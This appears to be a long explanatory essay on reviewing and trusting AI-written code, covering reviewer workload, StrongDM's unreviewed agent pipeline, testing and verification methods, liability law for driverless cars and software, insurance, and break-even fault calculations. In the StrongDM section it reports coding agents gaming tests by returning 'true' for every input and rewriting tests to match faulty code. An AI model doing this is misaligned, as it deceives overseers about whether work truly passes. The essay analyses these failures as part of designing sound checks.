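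Human approval catches faults only if the reviewer reads the change carefully. *What Is Code Review For?*, by the programmer who writes as Glyph, cites research suggesting that people can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines of code at a time. The figure is second-hand and must depend on the code, but it is good enough for a rough calculation. Suppose each engineer on a team writes 200 lines a day and reads 200 lines by a colleague, which fits into one sitting. If agents raise everyone's output tenfold, each engineer has 2,000 lines to read, or five full sittings a day. An engineer who still does only one sitting can carefully read a fifth of the code.

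Something like this happened, on a smaller scale, at the company that He and colleagues studied, where output roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. If the number of changes doubled along with output, people reviewed about 53% more changes than before, but about six times as many were merged without any human review. The company's steady revert rate therefore reflects a mixture of human and automated review, and is slightly more favorable to automated review than it first appears.

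At the company, AI-written changes were at least as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. To keep up, the company let work bypass its human reviewers, and late in the study it began letting an AI reviewer approve some changes automatically.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in public AI research projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The rate was below 30% for accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand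 lines over time, on both kinds of change. The number of changes seems to affect review more than whether an AI system wrote them.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant doesn't clearly solve the problem of having too much code to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with 2,590 respondents, found that 82% had used AI for review, and that these users reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of review than non-users. People with too many reviews may be more likely to use AI, so this doesn't show that the assistants make things worse, but it does suggest that they haven't removed the bottleneck.

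The quality of submissions matters as well as the quantity. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), about 61% of the reviewers surveyed called low-effort AI-generated changes from newcomers a problem, and 26% called them a major one. A maintainer may spend an hour rejecting a change that a newcomer produced in two minutes.

### Do reviewers become complacent?

Reviewers may also read less closely as they get used to agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes to open-source projects in 2025. People approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% of the time in the last tenth. (Approval rates are low because many reviews only leave comments.) Meanwhile, the average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

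Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were probably getting used to the agents and inspecting their work less. The typical agent change didn't get smaller, which suggests that the agents weren't submitting easier changes. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general either, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. All four agents they compared received updates during the study, and they didn't measure the code's quality. The drop in comments isn't conclusive, because people write fewer comments on a change they are happy to approve. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them, which would have made the later changes better. We therefore can't tell from the study whether reviewers had good reason to trust the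 agents or had become complacent.

A firm could test whether reviewers' growing trust in agents is deserved by planting known faults in the agents' changes and tracking how many the reviewers catch each month. Airports do much the same by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray scans their staff watch. If approvals rise and reviewers still catch the planted faults, the trust is probably deserved.

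Programmers disagree about whether they review AI-written code more or less closely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory from what they have written about it. Some say that polished code tempts them to read less closely, while others say that they distrust AI and read more closely. Many complain that no human formed an intention behind the code, so they have nobody to ask about it. If the sceptics are new to agents and the trusting ones have used them for a year, programmers may simply read less closely as they get used to agents.

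### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation they had little practice handling because of automation. They stalled the plane. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish objects to accounts that blame only them, because the design of the automation contributed to those mistakes.

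A senior engineer who must approve AI-assisted changes could end up in the same position. Suppose eight junior colleagues each send her ten changes a day. At five minutes per change, she would spend nearly seven hours on approvals, and five minutes isn't long enough to understand most changes. When a fault gets through, the record will show that she approved the change, but not that her manager set a workload that made careful reading impossible.

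The kernel's rule is much fairer to the person who signs than the rule the Financial Times reported at Amazon. A kernel contributor decides how many patches to send, and can send fewer if they don't have time to understand them. Under the reported Amazon rule, signers would have had no control over how much code arrived. A signature is meaningful only if the signer has time to read the change and can refuse it without being punished for the delay.

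Elish's idea doesn't excuse an engineer who has time to read the code but approves it unread. That engineer deserves some of the blame. But a firm doesn't make anyone safer by adding human approval mainly to have somebody to blame.

### What review teaches

Glyph thinks code review is above all for teaching. Established members of a team show newcomers how things are done, and newcomers bring ideas the team hadn't thought of. Review is also for spotting gaps in the automatic tools that should catch bugs. He thinks catching bugs was never the purpose of review itself, because people get tired, overlook what they aren't looking for and stop noticing a mistake they have seen ten times.

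Glyph goes too far on the first point. By Jones's estimates, formal inspection catches about twice as many faults as most kinds of testing, and even a hurried review will catch something. The point about teaching is stronger. If a reviewer tells a colleague that the shop already has a function for calculating refunds, the colleague will probably use it next time, and the reviewer can gradually stop checking for that mistake. A reviewer who knows a colleague's habits can also look for untested cases in a beginner's code or outdated methods in a veteran's.

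Review teaches a model very little. The firm can write the lesson into the agent's instructions, but Glyph doubts that this works for long, because models tend to follow instructions less reliably as the text they have to take into account grows. Glyph says it "probably never will" work, which is a bold prediction about a technology that changes every few months. Either way, when a reviewer finds an agent's mistake, the firm should add an automatic test that fails if the mistake comes back, because the test runs every time, whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

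Reviewing agents' code can still teach people. The engineer who asked for the change may learn that her request was ambiguous, and a junior engineer can learn a lot from a senior one who explains what is wrong with an agent's work. They lose these lessons too if an AI system reviews the code.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM makes software that controls which of a company's systems each employee can use. In July 2025 three of its engineers formed a team with the rule that people must not write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, describes how they tried to make this safe.

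The first attempt used ordinary tests, and the agents soon found shortcuts. One was to write a function that returns "true" for every input. That would be a disaster in access control, where the code often decides whether to let somebody in. An agent can also rewrite a test to match its faulty code if both are stored in the same place.

The team's solution has three parts:

- Hidden scenarios. The engineers describe what a user wants to do from beginning to end, and often keep the description where the coding agents can't see it. For example, a new employee joins the finance team, asks for access to its documents and gets it when her manager agrees. Machine-learning researchers hold back test data for the same reason, so that a model can't learn the answers in advance.
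- Replicas of outside services. StrongDM's product works with services such as Slack, Okta and Google Drive. The team had agents build working imitations of six of them, and simulated users can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these without hitting usage limits or breaking anything real.
- Satisfaction scores. An AI system judges whether each run through a scenario would probably have satisfied the user. If 970 of 1,000 runs would, the score is 97%.

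Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective (*How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, 2026). To build a replica of a service, the engineers gave an agent the service's public documentation. They required the replica to work with the software libraries that programmers already use to connect to the real service. This is a clever check because the agents didn't write those libraries.

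Willison was impressed, but he was surprised to see unreviewed code in security software. He also balked at the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement, which Willison calculates is about $20,000 a month.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes a more basic criticism. When similar AI systems write the code and judge it, the builder and the inspector may share blind spots, and adding more scenarios won't entirely remove them. According to the article, the code may turn out better than human-written code, but the greater risk is that when it fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it, because the engineers stopped reading code years earlier.

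Hiding the scenarios works well against an agent that games its tests, but less well against a misunderstanding that the agent and the judge share. The replicas have a similar weakness. If Slack's documentation is wrong about a detail, the replica and the product may both repeat the error, so the product works with the replica but fails with the real Slack. People do choose the scenarios, so the team has kept more human judgement than "no human review" suggests.

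A satisfaction score also doesn't show which runs failed. In the 3% that didn't satisfy the user, a page may have loaded slowly, or a dismissed employee may still have had access to payroll. And a score based on ordinary users is little evidence of how the software handles attackers, who matter a great deal to a company that sells access control. McCarthy's account includes no fault or incident rates, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

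### Robert Martin's gauntlet

Martin made a similar claim in July 2026 but relied on more conventional checks. He listed ordinary tests, tests written in structured English, quality metrics, measurements of how much of the code the tests exercise, and mutation testing. He said this "gauntlet" gave him very high confidence in code he hadn't read, and that he would have lost the agents' speed if he had read it.

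By October, according to Seemann, Martin had "walked back on his harness use". A harness is the set of tests and constraints around an agent. The phrase doesn't mean that Martin had gone back to reading code, so people should be careful about citing him as a convert to either side. His retreat does suggest that a method can look settled to an experienced programmer in July and need revising by October. He also reported his confidence in the method rather than a count of the faults that escaped.

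### Tests that are harder to fool

An ordinary test checks a single case, such as whether a customer of the online shop who pays $40 and cancels after ten minutes gets $40 back. Three other methods check much more.

Property-based testing checks a rule against many generated cases. For example, the programmer states that the refunds on an order must never add up to more than the customer paid, and a tool tries hundreds of random orders and sequences of clicks. If the cancel button issues another refund each time a customer presses it, the tool will probably find the bug, even if the programmer never thought of a customer pressing it twice. The tool then looks for the shortest sequence that still fails, which here is pay, cancel, cancel.

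Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes a small deliberate error in the code, such as changing "30 minutes or less" to "less than 30 minutes", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, no test covers a cancellation at exactly 30 minutes. Some tools replace a function's result with "true" and check whether any test fails. This check would have exposed the narrow tests that StrongDM's agents exploited.

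Formal verification proves mathematically that a rule holds for every possible input. Suppose a customer pays an amount *P*, the code keeps a running total *R* of what it has refunded, and it never pays a new refund *x* larger than *P* − *R*. The proof that refunds can't exceed the payment is short:

1. Before any refund, *R* is 0, so *R* ≤ *P*.
2. If *R* ≤ *P* and the code pays a refund *x* ≤ *P* − *R*, the new total is *R* + *x*, which is still at most *P*.
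3. So however many refunds the code pays, the total never exceeds *P*.

Testing a million random orders would not prove this for the next one. But the proof assumes that the code handles one refund at a time. If two requests arrive together and the code reads *R* as 0 for both, it can pay the full amount twice. Real proofs have to cover such cases or explicitly exclude them. Proofs for large programs also take far more work than this one, although AI systems can now do some of it.

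All three methods depend on the specification, which may be wrong. Code that never refunded anybody would obey the rule about refunds, just as "return true" passed StrongDM's tests. The shop also needs a rule that a customer who cancels within thirty minutes gets the money back. If that rule counts the thirty minutes from the payment when the shop meant from the order, even code proved to follow it will refund the wrong people.

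Somebody therefore has to check that the rules describe what the shop wants. This is easier than reading the code, because the rules for refunds might fill one page and the code fifty. But the check is easy to skip, particularly if an agent also wrote the rules and they look reasonable.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

No single check catches everything, so firms use several in a row. A later check adds less if it tends to miss the same faults as the earlier ones. Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 faults and the firm runs two checks that each catch 80% of faults when used alone. The second check will catch about 16 of the 20 faults the first one missed if their misses are independent, but none if both miss the same faults.

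| | Left after the first check | Caught by the second | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checks miss faults independently | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| The second misses half of what the first missed | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The second misses everything the first missed | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Two and a half times as many faults reach users in the middle row as in the top row. The firm won't see this if it tests each check separately, because the second check can still catch 80 of the original 100 faults, 70 of which the first check also catches. To measure the overlap, the firm has to run both checks on the same set of known faults.

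Adding more checks of the same kind reduces escaped faults slowly. If each new check also misses half of the faults that reach it, the firm needs two more to get from 10 escaped faults to below 4. A check that fails for different reasons would help more. Models often make the same mistakes, so a second model would probably help less than a proof, a security tester or a person who knows the business.

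An AI reviewer can still add a good deal to human review. Sashiko, an automated reviewer for the Linux kernel, reportedly finds 53.6% of the bugs that human reviewers missed and that later needed fixing, according to Cafe Bedouin's *The Tag They Had to Invent*. If that is right, it misses slightly under half of what people missed, close to the middle row. But the figure is self-reported and second-hand, and it doesn't count false alarms. The underlying model may also have seen some of the fixes in its training data.

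People may also relax when they know that another check exists, which can cancel its benefit. Suppose a human reviewer working alone catches 80% of 100 faults, so 20 escape. The firm then adds an AI reviewer that catches half of the faults before she sees the code. If she starts to read less closely and catches only 60% of the remaining 50, 20 faults still escape, the same number as before.

### Detection, explanation and responsibility

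A human reviewer who reads a change properly can find faults in it, explain it afterwards and answer for having approved it. The substitutes mostly do only one of these:

| Check | Detection | Explanation | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review and sign-off | Good, if there is time to read | Good, if the reviewer understood the change | A named person |
| Sign-off without reading | None | None | A name, and possibly a moral crumple zone |
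| AI review | Useful, but may share the author's blind spots | Fluent, but may be wrong | None |
| Hidden scenarios and replicas | Good for problems that ordinary users would meet | Shows what failed, but seldom why | None |
| Property-based and mutation testing | Good for broken rules and weak tests | Gives an example that fails | None |
| Formal verification | Complete for the rule it proves, within its assumptions | States exactly what the code guarantees | None |

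Detection is the easiest of the three to replace. Automatic methods are already better than a tired engineer in her fifth review session of the day at catching violations of a clearly stated rule. Explanation is harder to replace. StrongDM's engineers can tell a customer which scenarios a release passed, and can replay a failure until they find its cause, but they would start with code that none of them knows.

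Tests can't take over responsibility, so a firm that stops reading its agents' code has to change what its engineers sign for. The engineer at the online shop can't honestly vouch for fifty pages of refund code she has never read. But she can examine the page of rules, the choice of scenarios and the decision that these were enough to release the code, and she can refuse to release it if they fall short, so she can sign for those instead.

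## Who is liable when a driverless car or AI-written code does harm?

An engineer who signs for a release makes a promise to her firm, but courts and regulators decide who has to compensate a customer, repair a product or stop selling it, and they may disregard what she signed. They have more experience with driverless cars than with AI-written code. In California, a low crash rate has not been enough to protect a company from sanctions.

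### Sanctions in California

In October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's permits to test and operate cars without a driver, but let it continue testing with a safety driver. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists legal grounds including that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM “Misrepresented” The Autonomous Cars’ Safety* quotes a DMV explanation that Cruise did not show officials the footage of the car moving again after its first stop, and that they learned of that movement from another agency. Cruise disputed this at the time. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

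Waymo has kept its permits, but regulators have acted against it over incidents that hurt nobody. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. In December Waymo announced a recall in the form of a software update. It thought its recent fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

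NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a later violation in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

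There is a reason to investigate only the Waymo, even if a defender of positive risk balance could call that a double standard. A weakness in Waymo's system can recur across its whole fleet, whereas police can deal with five drivers one at a time. The case also shows an advantage of holding the company responsible for both the software and the assistant, since nobody has to decide which was more at fault before ordering a repair.

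In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry into Waymo, covering 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

California's freeway ban also followed a recall that did not fix the problem. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because they failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Driverless Waymos can return to the state's freeways only after the company shows the DMV that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV imposed the ban even though, according to Waymo, the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Los Angeles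 Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling.

Until this year, California police couldn't ticket a driverless car, because state law allowed a citation only for a licensed person. Officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and couldn't cite it. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance". The manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour, a DMV spokesman says in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). The notice triggers a DMV review. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the DMV can limit where and how fast its cars drive, or suspend or revoke its permit, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

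### A company in the driver's place

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out more fully who is responsible. The government must write safety principles that aim to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall, so positive risk balance is one of several requirements in the Act.

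Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives. The company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding, but must still take over when the car properly signals them to. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding safety information from them, is a crime for which senior managers can also be liable.

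Under an earlier British law, the car's insurer pays victims first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to wait while the companies argue. The 2024 Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, much like the blameless reviews at software firms. In 2025 the government said it would start the whole system in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

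### When the driver stays responsible

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes by itself, but a person has to watch the road. Seemann (2026) reports that the Danish traffic authority provisionally approved the system in June 2026 and left the driver responsible for the car. He expects drivers to pay less attention as the system gets better, until many spend most of a journey on their phones. He says that when somebody eventually dies, the driver will face a charge of involuntary manslaughter, even if a software error caused the crash.

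In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had failed at her job, but the job was to monitor a car that rarely required her to intervene, which is the situation Elish's moral crumple zone describes.

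Civil courts can divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer, so a warning that the driver must pay attention doesn't always protect the manufacturer. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal crash in which a driver using its Autopilot had reached for his dropped phone. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

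An engineer who must approve an AI agent's changes is in much the same position as a Tesla driver. A firm that releases code that nobody has read is closer to Waymo, except that no general law makes a particular company responsible for how the code was written.

### Who could pay for a fault in code?

Waymo develops its driving software and answers to regulators for the cars that use it. For AI-written code, these roles may belong to several parties:

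| Party | Why it might be liable | What may protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Its model wrote the fault | Contract terms, and the fact that it can't foresee every use |
| Tool vendor | Its product gave the model access or lacked a safeguard | Contract terms |
| Employer | It chose the agent and the checks, and released the code | Contract terms with business customers, but much less against people who are injured |
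| Engineer | She delegated the work or approved the release carelessly | Her employer usually pays |
| Business customer | It used the faulty software to serve its own customers | A claim against its supplier, often capped |

One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, and the online shop is an employer that also uses the code it releases. A shopper whose refund goes missing would normally claim against the shop, because her contract is with the shop. If a stranger could read her orders, the shop would also be responsible for poor security under European data protection law.

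The shop could not pass the blame to the agent, because the agent isn't a legal person. In 2024 Air Canada in effect argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. That case concerned a chatbot's advice, though, and courts have yet to settle how a firm and its suppliers should share a loss from AI-written code.

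### What the tool vendors promise

Model makers will probably escape blame by saying that they never meant anyone to use their systems without human supervision, according to Seemann's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026). The contract terms for two of the best-known coding tools, as they stood in 2025, point the same way:

| Risk | Anthropic's commercial terms | GitHub Copilot's terms for businesses |
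|---|---|---|
| Somebody claims that the output infringes copyright | Anthropic defends the customer and pays any judgment, with exceptions | GitHub defends the customer, provided that a filter blocks suggestions matching public code |
| The code has a fault | The customer must judge whether the output is suitable and whether a person should review it | The customer is responsible for its code, including accepted suggestions |

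Anthropic's copyright promise excluded claims arising from the customer's changes to the output or from combining it with other technology. The second exclusion could matter a great deal, since programmers nearly always combine generated code with something else. Vendors often revise their terms, so a firm has to check the version it accepted.

For most other claims, Anthropic limited its liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose the shop pays $24,000 a year for its agents, and a fault in their code costs it $2 million. Even if the shop proved that Anthropic was at fault, it would recover at most 1.2% of its loss.

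The vendors have a reasonable defence. They can reduce copyright risk for every customer through training and filters, but they don't know whether a function will end up in a dashboard or a radiotherapy machine. A vendor that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge all its customers for the most dangerous uses. However, vendors know far more than their customers about how the model fails, and a low liability cap gives them little financial reason to fix a rare fault that mainly hurts other people.

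### European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that member states had to adopt by that date. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

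A person who claims under the directive has to prove three things:

1. The product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.
2. The person suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers. This includes injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that the person didn't use for work.
3. The defect caused the damage.

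The person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A maker that carefully tested its agents' code is still liable if the product was defective, and having fewer faults than human-written software is no defence in itself. The maker cannot avoid this liability through its licence terms. It is usually not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but this defence does not cover a defect that was missed merely because no one read the code.

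Courts can also order a maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. A firm that doesn't understand its own code would struggle to rebut such a claim.

The directive doesn't cover many of the losses that software causes. Businesses can't claim under it, and neither can a shopper who has only lost money. If a photo app destroys a family's pictures, its maker may have to pay, but a shop's failure to issue a refund falls under ordinary contract law.

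It is less clear whether an injured person could claim against the model maker. The directive counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers, so a coding agent can be a defective product. But its introductory text says "the mere source code of software" is information, not a product, and an agent that writes code for a medical device isn't part of the finished device. Suing the device's maker would be much easier. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over harm from AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

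The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, sets security duties that apply whether or not anyone sues. It covers most connected devices and software products, but generally not websites like the shop's. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. Most other duties, including secure design and free security updates, start on 11 December 2027. Authorities will be able to order a dangerous product off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

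### American law

The United States has no comparable general law on software liability. Business customers mostly depend on their contracts, which often disclaim responsibility for faults and cap what the supplier will pay. People who are injured can sue for negligence, but many states don't allow a negligence claim if a fault costs someone money without injuring anyone or damaging property. American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product for strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

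Negligence depends on whether the firm took reasonable care. American judges sometimes apply a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose reading a code change costs the shop $50 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a $200,000 loss. The expected saving is $200, so failing to read the change looks negligent. At the same odds, the expected saving for a dashboard whose failure would cost $5,000 is only $5, which is less than the $50 cost of reading the change.

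Under this test, the shop has to explain why it skipped an easy check that would probably have prevented the harm, even if its agents make fewer faults than its engineers did. A low fault rate still helps, because it lowers *P*. But judges and juries rarely have such exact numbers, and there is no settled standard of care for AI-written code.

Contractual caps on liability don't always apply either. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines said it lost $500 million. Delta claims that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to proceed with a claim of gross negligence, which could let it recover more than the cap in its contract. The judge didn't decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, but a firm that releases unread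 code with hardly any testing could face a similar claim.

### When individuals are punished

Programmers also worry about being punished personally. Seemann imagines an engineer telling a judge that an AI system wrote the bug. The judge replies that the engineer approved the release, and that a court can imprison the engineer but not a language model. Seemann warns that elaborate tests may not help. In his earlier post, he predicts that managers will say they paid the engineer to understand the technology, so the scapegoat will be someone near the bottom of the organisation.

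His example is James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer whom an American court sentenced to 40 months in prison and fined $200,000 in 2017 over the diesel emissions scandal. But Liang had helped to develop the software used to cheat on the tests, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Because he took part in a deliberate fraud, his case shows only that working for a large company doesn't protect someone who knowingly helps it break the law, not that courts imprison engineers for ordinary faults.

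Seemann's comparison with Danish drivers has a similar weakness. A driver has a specific legal duty to watch the road, but an engineer usually has no such duty to read every code change. Serious crimes also normally require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. An engineer could be at real risk of criminal liability if she released unread code for a radiotherapy machine after colleagues had warned her that it was unsafe, but probably not if she missed a fault in a refund button.

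The case of the British bank TSB is a better example of punishment without fraud. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that failed, leaving many unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier properly. This supports Seemann's view that responsibility can fall on a person who didn't write the code. But Abarca was a senior manager with legal duties under banking rules, not a junior programmer.

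### What insurers cover

Insurance determines whether a liable firm can pay. A software company may have professional liability insurance for losses that its mistakes cause clients, cyber insurance for attacks, and general liability insurance for injuries and property damage. Many older policies don't mention AI. Such a policy may cover faulty AI-written code if it covers faulty code in general, but the firm and its insurer could easily disagree about this after a large loss.

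Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury or damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which would apply to any claim arising from the use of AI. This could remove nearly all cover from a firm whose AI agents write most of its code. A particular policy may not include either exclusion, however.

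Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such policies usually depend on an assessment of a particular system, so a firm that often changes models may find them hard to use.

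### Could code copy the rules for cars?

The easiest feature of driverless-car law to copy for software would be a named responsible company. Legislators could make whoever releases software for an important use legally responsible for it, whichever model wrote the code, and let that company recover money from its suppliers. The EU directive already does something close to this for injuries. The main drawback is that small firms would bear risks created by much larger model makers. A victim also gains little if the named company can't pay. Britain addresses this by requiring the company to have enough money, but a similar rule for software would keep some small firms out of the market.

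Compulsory incident reports would be harder to introduce but would fill a larger gap. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover a fault that charges customers twice or stops an ambulance dispatch system, unless it also affects security. It also doesn't require makers to state whether an AI system wrote the code or how many changes they made, so researchers couldn't calculate fault rates from its reports. If a firm had 20 reportable incidents a year and spent a day on each, reporting would take about a month of one engineer's time. A bank could easily spare that, but a volunteer who maintains a free program could not. Firms might also hide incidents or define them narrowly, so Cruise's punishment for concealment matters as a precedent.

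A regulator can withdraw permission only from a firm that needs it. Waymo needs a permit to operate, but anyone can publish a program without one. Licensing all software would cover everything from flight controls to a restaurant's online menu, which would be expensive and bring little benefit in most cases. A licence just for AI-written code would also be hard to enforce, since few contributors to Linux disclosed their use of AI even when the rules required it. And if a regulator suspended a popular coding model, work could stop at thousands of firms that had used it safely.

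Regulators of banks, aircraft, cars and medical devices already have similar powers. They could set conditions for using code that nobody has read in their industries and suspend any product or service that didn't meet them, without licensing programmers or deciding who wrote each line. These conditions would not cover online shops, where contracts, refunds and data protection law already deal with most of the likely harm. Nor would they cover software that nobody expected to be dangerous, such as a free component that a hospital system depends on.

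## What error rates and safeguards would justify delegation?

For most software, no regulator sets conditions for using code that nobody has read, so each firm has to set its own. A firm can start by calculating the highest fault rate at which delegating work to an agent costs no more than leaving it with engineers.

### The break-even rate

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a change is faulty
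- *d*, the chance that the checks catch the fault
- *C*, the average loss if the fault escapes
- *S*, the amount saved on each change by using the agent

The expected loss per change is *p*(1 − *d*)*C*. Write *p*₁ and *d*₁ for the engineers, and *p*₂ and *d*₂ for the agent. Delegation breaks even when the agent's expected loss equals the engineers' expected loss plus the saving:

*p*₂(1 − *d*₂)*C* = *p*₁(1 − *d*₁)*C* + *S*

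Suppose 5% of the engineers' changes are faulty, their checks catch 60% of the faults, and each escaped fault costs $1,000. Escaped faults then cost an average of $20 per change (0.05 × 0.4 × $1,000). If nobody reviews the agent's changes and its tests catch only 30% of faults, the average cost is $700 × *p*₂, where *p*₂ is the agent's fault rate. To match the engineers, that rate can be at most about 2.9% (20 ÷ 700). If using the agent also saves $10 per change, the rate can be as high as about 4.3% (30 ÷ 700).

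Without review, the agent therefore needs a lower fault rate to justify delegation. With the same checks as the engineers, it could match them at 5%. The saving raises the acceptable rate, and a large saving can raise it too far. At a saving of $20 a change, the agent breaks even at 5.7%, although it makes more faults than the engineers and twice as many reach users.

Unreviewed agent code can break even with engineers' code and still cost more than reviewed agent code. Suppose the agent's fault rate is 4%. Without review, its faults cost $28 a change and it saves $10, for a net cost of $18. If a person reviews its changes, the loss from faults falls to $16. Even if review uses up $6 of the saving, the net cost is only $12. Both arrangements cost less than the engineers' $20, but the firm should keep the reviewer.

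Estimating *d* requires care because checks may catch mostly cheap faults. Suppose nine faults cost $100 each and a tenth costs $9,100, an average of $1,000. A check that catches six of the $100 faults catches 60% of the faults but prevents only 6% of the harm. The formula also compares individual changes, so it leaves out the harm from any extra changes that a fast agent makes.

### Who gets the saving?

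The formula compares the firm's saving with the total loss, as if the same people got the saving and bore the loss. Suppose the online shop bears only $200 of each $1,000 loss and its customers bear the rest. If the shop counted only its own money, it would break even when 10% of the agent's changes were faulty. The shop's $10 saving per change would then cover its own added losses, but its customers' average loss per change would rise from $16 to $56.

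The shop could fix this by compensating customers in full, so that its own accounts include the whole loss. Or it could ignore the saving when judging harm to others, and require the agent to reach 2.9%. This is stricter than applying positive risk balance to first drafts, but it is the same standard applied to the faults that reach customers.

### When an average isn't enough

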